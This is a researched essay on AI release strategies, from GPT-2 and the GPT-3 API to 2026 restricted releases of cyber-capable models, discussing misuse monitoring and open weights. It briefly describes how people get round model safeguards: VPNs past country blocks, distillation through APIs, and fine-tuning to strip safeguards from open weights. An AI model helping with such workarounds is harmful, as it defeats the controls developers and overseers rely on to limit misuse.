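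The same report describes a romance scam, probably run from Cambodia, that involved ChatGPT accounts and one API customer. A chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist drew in young Indonesian men, and scammers then pressed them to pay for a series of "missions". OpenAI thought the scam was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month, but it based its estimates of the damage mainly on what the scammers typed and couldn't verify them. Closing the accounts may well have protected other people, at least until the scammers found another model, but it came too late for those already defrauded.

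In October 2026 OpenAI reported two influence campaigns that had already had some success. On its impact scale of 1 to 6, where few campaigns score above 2, it gave a Russian campaign a 5 and an Iranian one a 4. They were the first it had reported as high-impact (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*). The Russian group apparently controlled a research centre in Latin America whose local staff did not know whom they were working for. During protests in Bolivia in May, the group released a fake recording of a water company employee claiming that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz, and the government had to issue a denial.

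The Iranian campaign invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles, counting republished ones, in about a dozen outlets. It published them over about 15 months, from July 2025 to October 2026, according to Antoniuk (2026) in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. OpenAI doesn't allow access from Russia, but the Russian operators got around this with VPNs, which hide where a user is connecting from.

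This hardly counts as prevention, and the campaigns may not have needed OpenAI. The research centre's staff wrote most of its material themselves, and OpenAI thought both operations closely resembled those from before AI, with some of the work made easier. But monitoring did help to expose them. The Russian operators had used ChatGPT to write reports about wages, hiring and firing at the centre, which led OpenAI to conclude that they probably ran it. OpenAI would never have seen documents like these by searching public forums, as it did in 2019 to look for misuse of GPT-2.

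### What researchers could not do

Scientists studying GPT-3 through the API could not see its activations (how strongly each unit in the network responds to a given input), change individual weights, search the training data or compare versions of the model from different points in its training.

Connor Leahy's research group, which trained its own open models, ran an experiment that would have been impossible on the API. The group trained classifiers to detect qualities such as rudeness from the activations in each layer of a model. The classifiers improved with each layer until the last, where their performance collapsed. Leahy told Shevlane that nearly everything interesting about GPT-3 was in those intermediate stages. Another researcher complained that, because the training data was hidden, nobody could tell whether GPT-3 had worked out an answer or reproduced one from online text.

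Money was a problem too. One student had a monthly quota and had to choose which experiments to run on the largest model. OpenAI gave some academics free access, and one group used so much that it became the API's third-biggest customer for a couple of weeks, which led to an awkward conversation about the cost.

But one OpenAI employee told Shevlane, reasonably, that researchers still understood so little about small models that they didn't need the largest ones for this kind of work. The API also reached far more researchers than the GPT-2 partnerships had. Its academic programme included more than 15 universities, up from four partners in 2019, and OpenAI didn't have to trust any of the universities with a copy of the model. Researchers used the API to study GPT-3's truthfulness, its bias against Muslims and its ability to learn from examples.

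Shevlane thinks OpenAI could have given researchers more access without releasing the weights, for example by letting them search the training data or use versions of the model saved during training. If so, some of the limits on researchers came from how OpenAI ran its API, not from the decision to release GPT-3 through one.

Offering a model only through an API makes results harder to reproduce. When Hendrycks and colleagues tested GPT-3 on high school mathematics, they reported which versions they used, how they wrote the prompts and which settings they chose. Anyone with a copy of the weights could repeat such a test decades later, but through an API they can do so only while the company still offers that exact model. If the company withdraws it, nobody can check the published scores. A company could promise to keep old versions running for researchers, but that costs money and the company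 could change its mind.

### Dependence on one company

Developers were even more exposed. In 2021 Latitude got all its language models from OpenAI, and it writes in AI Dungeon's account that the risk of a shutdown "was real", so it rushed out a filter it knew was simple. The game's rating on Google's app store fell from a high of 4.8 to 2.6, according to Utah Business' *Latitude Games' AI Dungeon was changing the face of AI-generated content*. Latitude also needed OpenAI's approval to tell players about the leak to 4chan, and getting it took longer than Latitude would have liked. Latitude has since changed its main supplier, and the game no longer depends on a single one.

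But OpenAI could control developers only because they depended on it. If Latitude could have ignored OpenAI's complaints about its filter, it could also have ignored the demand to stop sexual stories about children. OpenAI could have given Latitude more time, a clearer policy from the start and an independent appeal without losing this control. Having several suppliers protects developers from unfair treatment, but it also lets less scrupulous developers switch to one with looser rules.

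### The publicity of July 2020

API users brought GPT-3 the attention its researchers had tried to avoid. Shevlane collected about 63,000 tweets that mentioned GPT-3 between 12 and 22 July. The number rose from almost none to about 900 every three hours, not counting retweets, and Google searches peaked in the same week. The most popular tweets showed GPT-3 writing working software, which it did much better for these users than it had for OpenAI's own researchers.

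Whether this did any harm depends on how one thinks AI should develop. People who fear that labs will build very powerful systems before they know how to make them safe would rather not advertise how well current methods work. Leahy shares this fear but blames the paper, which showed that simply making a model bigger could make it much more capable. Leahy thinks 99.9% of the damage was done the moment the paper came out. Rival labs read such papers whether or not the public does, so the demonstrations probably taught them less than they taught everyone else. OpenAI also learned from its users what its model could do. It would have had to withhold GPT-3 entirely to avoid the attention, since people would have posted the same demonstrations if it had published the weights.

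## Who copied the method, and was it the right lesson?

By 2022, AI21 and another language-model company, Cohere, were also selling access to their models through APIs. In June of that year, they joined OpenAI in publishing *Best practices for deploying language models* (2022), which advised providers to ban harmful uses such as spam, fraud and astroturfing. It suggested enforcing the ban with rate limits, content filters, monitoring, and approval of each application before it went live, all of which OpenAI had used with GPT-3.

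The three companies hoped their advice would also help developers who published their models. Some of it would, such as the advice to test a model thoroughly and document its weaknesses, but the advice on monitoring and rate limits would not.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology all gave statements of support. So did Percy Liang, who directs Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, though he wanted academics and civil society to help write more detailed rules. None of them promised in these statements to adopt any particular safeguard.

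Selling access is only weak evidence that these companies were concerned about safety, as it was for OpenAI. Safeguards are better evidence, since they cost money and turn customers away. AI21 and Cohere at least endorsed them publicly, but there is little public evidence of how strictly either company vetted its customers. By 2023 most releases of leading models, including GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2, offered access only through online interfaces. *Structured Access for Third Party Research* credits this approach with making misuse easier to prevent and models easier to sell, so adopting it doesn't show whether a company was motivated by safety or sales.

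### Structured access and the release scale

Shevlane named the general method in *Structured access* (2022). The idea is to let people use a model at arm's length, so that they get its safe capabilities without its dangerous ones. The developer has to restrict what people do with the model and stop them from getting around the restrictions by modifying or reverse engineering it.

Shevlane's *Sharing Powerful AI Models* uses GPT-3 as its main example of releasing a model through an API. Labs had not shared many of the most capable recent models at all, so an API could be the more open choice. Shevlane's main reservation was that OpenAI alone decided which applications to allow. One proposed remedy was to have a neutral third party decide instead. Another proposal was to let researchers submit code for the developer to run on the model and receive only the results.

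Irene Solaiman, the lead author of OpenAI's 2019 report on GPT-2, had moved to Hugging Face by the time she put these options on a scale. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, distinguished six levels:

| Level | What outsiders get | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | At most an announcement | DeepMind's Gopher |
| Staged | Access that grows in steps | GPT-2 |
| Hosted | A simple interface on the developer's servers | Midjourney, ChatGPT |
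| API | A way to call the model from their own software | GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The weights, but not every other component | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | The weights, training data, code and documentation | GPT-J, BLOOM |

Solaiman found that developers restricted language models more often after GPT-2's staged release. Models with fewer than six billion parameters still tended to be open, while large companies tended to close their more powerful ones. The timing fits the idea that OpenAI changed the field's habits, but the models were also becoming more valuable, which could also explain the restrictions. Google and DeepMind most often kept their models fully closed, so they had copied OpenAI in withholding models but did not give outsiders access as it had.

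### The developers who published anyway

Connor Leahy's research group, EleutherAI, published the language models GPT-Neo and GPT-J, along with its text collection, the Pile. In 2022 BigScience, a collaboration of more than 1,000 researchers, built the multilingual model BLOOM in the open. Both groups treated openness as a founding principle. Meta released OPT-175B the same year, and both models were about as large as GPT-3. An OpenAI employee had estimated the company's lead at a year at most. Models of that size became downloadable after about two years, though they weren't necessarily as good as GPT-3.

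The main argument for publishing is about power. Solaiman notes that only a few rich companies can build such models, which gives them influence over how the models behave and where the field goes. Some developers also publish for commercial reasons. In its 2024 comment to the US telecommunications agency NTIA, OpenAI listed branding, recruitment and attracting outside developers. Foster (2025), in *Openness in AI and downstream governance*, calls this kind of motive "strategic market openness" and cites Meta's Llama models, which businesses can reuse for free, with some limits. A company can therefore make money from either choice.

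In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of two language models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, the first language model weights it had published since GPT-2. It kept its strongest models behind the API. In the NTIA comment, OpenAI had said that before publishing weights a developer should test what a malicious user could do by fine-tuning the model, because anyone with the weights can often remove the safeguards. OpenAI ran such a test on gpt-oss-120b before the release.

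An open model of similar strength limits the misuse that the API's controls can prevent. If spammers can download a model that writes spam as well as OpenAI's does, closing their accounts only delays and inconveniences them. The controls still matter for anything that open models can't yet do.

By late 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese, and they were some months behind the strongest American ones. Foster had described the licences of earlier Chinese models, such as DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, as close to open source.

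In 2020 OpenAI cited the cost of running GPT-3 as a reason to offer an API. Running a model is also much less of an obstacle now. Willison (2024) noted in *GPT-2 five years later* that by June 2024 people could download models much larger than GPT-2. In November 2026 he posted about running Qwen 3.8, a 27-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on a laptop.

Licences have not restored the control that developers lose when they publish a model's weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites allegations that people put Meta's open-weight models to military use even though the licence forbade it. The paper proposes that only researchers with verified credentials be allowed to download the riskiest models. Even this restriction is hard to enforce, because researchers can pass the weights on. Stability AI planned to offer its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on a hosted service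 before publishing the weights, but according to Solaiman, the weights leaked after 12 days.

### Copying a model through its API

Even when a developer keeps a model's weights private, a competitor can use distillation to train another model to do much of what the original does. Structured access is supposed to prevent this and other ways of getting around restrictions. An API can also leak facts about the model. Solaiman mentions that EleutherAI's testing software helped people work out the sizes of the GPT-3 models behind OpenAI's API.

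OpenAI's usage caps were unlikely to stop distillation completely, since a well-funded competitor could become a large customer or spread its requests over many accounts. But distillation takes money, time and a capable model to train, and the original developer may notice it. Competitors would not have needed to distil the model if OpenAI had published its weights.

### Was OpenAI too cautious with GPT-2?

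In its NTIA comment, OpenAI said that publishing weights and offering an API both had a place. It pointed out that it had published the weights of some models, such as Whisper, which transcribes speech. But it still offered its flagship models only through APIs and products.

The comment also left out parts of the history. OpenAI said that seeing little misuse of GPT-2 had given it the confidence to publish the full model, but did not mention the copies that other groups had already released. In explaining the GPT-3 API, OpenAI quoted the 2020 passages about revenue and misuse but omitted the reason that had held up worst, that the models were too large for most people to run.

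A year later OpenAI was more critical of its caution in 2019. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in early March 2025, OpenAI wrote that it used to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across all kinds of tasks, to arrive in a sudden jump. The only way to prepare for such a jump, it wrote, was to treat weak systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power", as it had treated GPT-2. It now expected steady progress, in which the way to make the next system safe was to release the current one and learn from it, an approach it calls iterative deployment.

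Miles Brundage, who had helped plan GPT-2's release and later led OpenAI's policy research, accused the company of rewriting history. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, quotes Brundage as saying that the GPT-2 release was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment, because OpenAI had released the model in steps and shared what it learned at each step. He said this approach had not depended on expecting a sudden jump. Brundage worried that the post put the burden of proof on people who raise concerns, so a company would keep releasing models unless someone had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

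The record mostly supports Brundage on the motive. In February 2019 OpenAI justified withholding GPT-2 by citing ordinary misuse such as spam and fake news. Some staff also wanted to practise for stronger models. This is the best evidence for OpenAI's later account, but they could have wanted to practise without expecting a sudden jump. Jack Clark, who worked on the release, recalls that GPT-2 made the team think of the successors they could build by scaling it up, which sounds as if they expected steady progress.

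"100% consistent" is an overstatement, though. OpenAI did not announce a staged release until May, three months after it first withheld the model. It also could not undo a stage once it had released it, so the GPT-3 API, whose rules OpenAI could change, suited iterative deployment better.

Clark, who later joined Anthropic, was harder on the GPT-2 decision than Brundage. In a June 2024 essay in *Import AI*, he wrote that every misuse OpenAI had listed happened, but mostly much later, with far better models, and so far with less serious effects than expected. The most disruptive use was probably producing low-grade content to make money, which OpenAI had not listed. Clark also thought OpenAI should have run more experiments. It had compared GPT-2's news stories with real ones, but had no experiment to support its warning about impersonation.

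Clark suspects that withholding GPT-2 led to more copies, because people wanted to prove OpenAI wrong. The Grover team and the Brown students suggest that restricting access encouraged replication, although both also wanted a model to study. Publishing the full model in February 2019 might have led to fewer copies, but it would have given everyone access immediately, including anyone planning to misuse it.

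Clark's argument about cost is stronger. He estimates that training GPT-2 cost about $50,000 in 2019 and about $250 in 2024, a 200-fold drop, and concludes that nobody can control a technology that gets cheaper so quickly. He seems right about any one model. But a developer can still use an API to control access to its newest model while that model is expensive to copy, then do the same with the next one. This delays uncontrolled access, and how much the delay helps depends on what people do in that time.

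Clark also observed that OpenAI had imagined misuse by people with skills and resources like its own, but that much of the annoying or disruptive misuse grew only once anyone could use the models through simple interfaces such as ChatGPT. This counts against the API. OpenAI's services let it watch its users, but they also gave access to many people who could never have run the weights themselves.

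### Selective access in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it considered too dangerous for general release because it was so good at finding security weaknesses in software. The company gave a small group of organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing (Fortune, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public*, 2026). It later extended access to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries (Anthropic, *Claude Mythos 5.2*).

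On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone. It had safeguards against infrastructure hacking and sensitive biology questions, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Vetted partners got Mythos 5, with some of the safeguards lifted.

The US Commerce Department then barred foreigners from using either model, which in effect forced Anthropic to withdraw both, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. Anthropic disputed how serious the problem was, arguing, according to Techopedia, that researchers could reproduce the same behaviour on other models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. If so, withdrawing Fable did little to keep that ability from attackers. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July with a retrained classifier, which government testers found blocked the technique in more than 99% of attempts. Anthropic restored Mythos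 5 to some US organisations after the government approved it.

OpenAI had meanwhile prepared a new model, GPT-5.6. In late June Sam Altman told staff that the government wanted it to go to a short list of trusted partners first and would be "approving access customer by customer". *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) traced the request to talks with two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology policy. According to *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* (Stan, 2026), about 20 partners got access, and the government had approved each by name.

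OpenAI went along with this but objected to it becoming standard practice. Its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) argued that such a process kept the best tools from the people who needed them, including those defending against cyberattacks. In OpenAI's tests, the model had found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but had not produced a complete working attack on its own. After further government testing, OpenAI set the public launch for 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. A White House official told Axios that the government had given no permission because none was required, and that companies alone decided when to release models. That account is hard to reconcile with what Altman told his staff, even if OpenAI had no legal duty to comply.

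| | GPT-3, 2020 | Mythos, 2026 | GPT-5.6, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the users | OpenAI | Anthropic, later also limited by the US government | OpenAI, with the government approving each partner |
| Main harm feared | Spam, disinformation and uses nobody had foreseen | Attacks on software | Attacks on software |
| When access widened | After 17 months, when OpenAI trusted its safety features | After about two months for the public version, Fable 5; Mythos stayed restricted | After 13 days, following government tests |

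In 2020 OpenAI mostly judged whether a customer's product was safe enough to launch. At least for Mythos, the 2026 restrictions had the more specific purpose of letting defenders find and fix weaknesses before attackers had the same tool. OpenAI had described this approach in its NTIA comment, comparing it to security researchers who keep quiet about a flaw until someone has fixed it. Such a delay can do some good even if other developers soon catch up, provided defenders use it.

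The restrictions also fit awkwardly with OpenAI's 2025 account of steady progress. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative had told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when developers release often and change little each time. Anthropic called Mythos a "step change", and OpenAI used the same phrase for GPT-5.6 to explain its phased release. The 2025 post did allow for limiting some future models to trusted users.

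All of this depended on the companies keeping the weights. Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5, improve its safeguards and bring it back. OpenAI had wanted this kind of control when it chose an API for GPT-3. But the same control let the US government cut off foreign customers who had done nothing wrong. By the release of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic was offering its restricted model to vetted cyberdefenders and life scientists, but still not to the general public.
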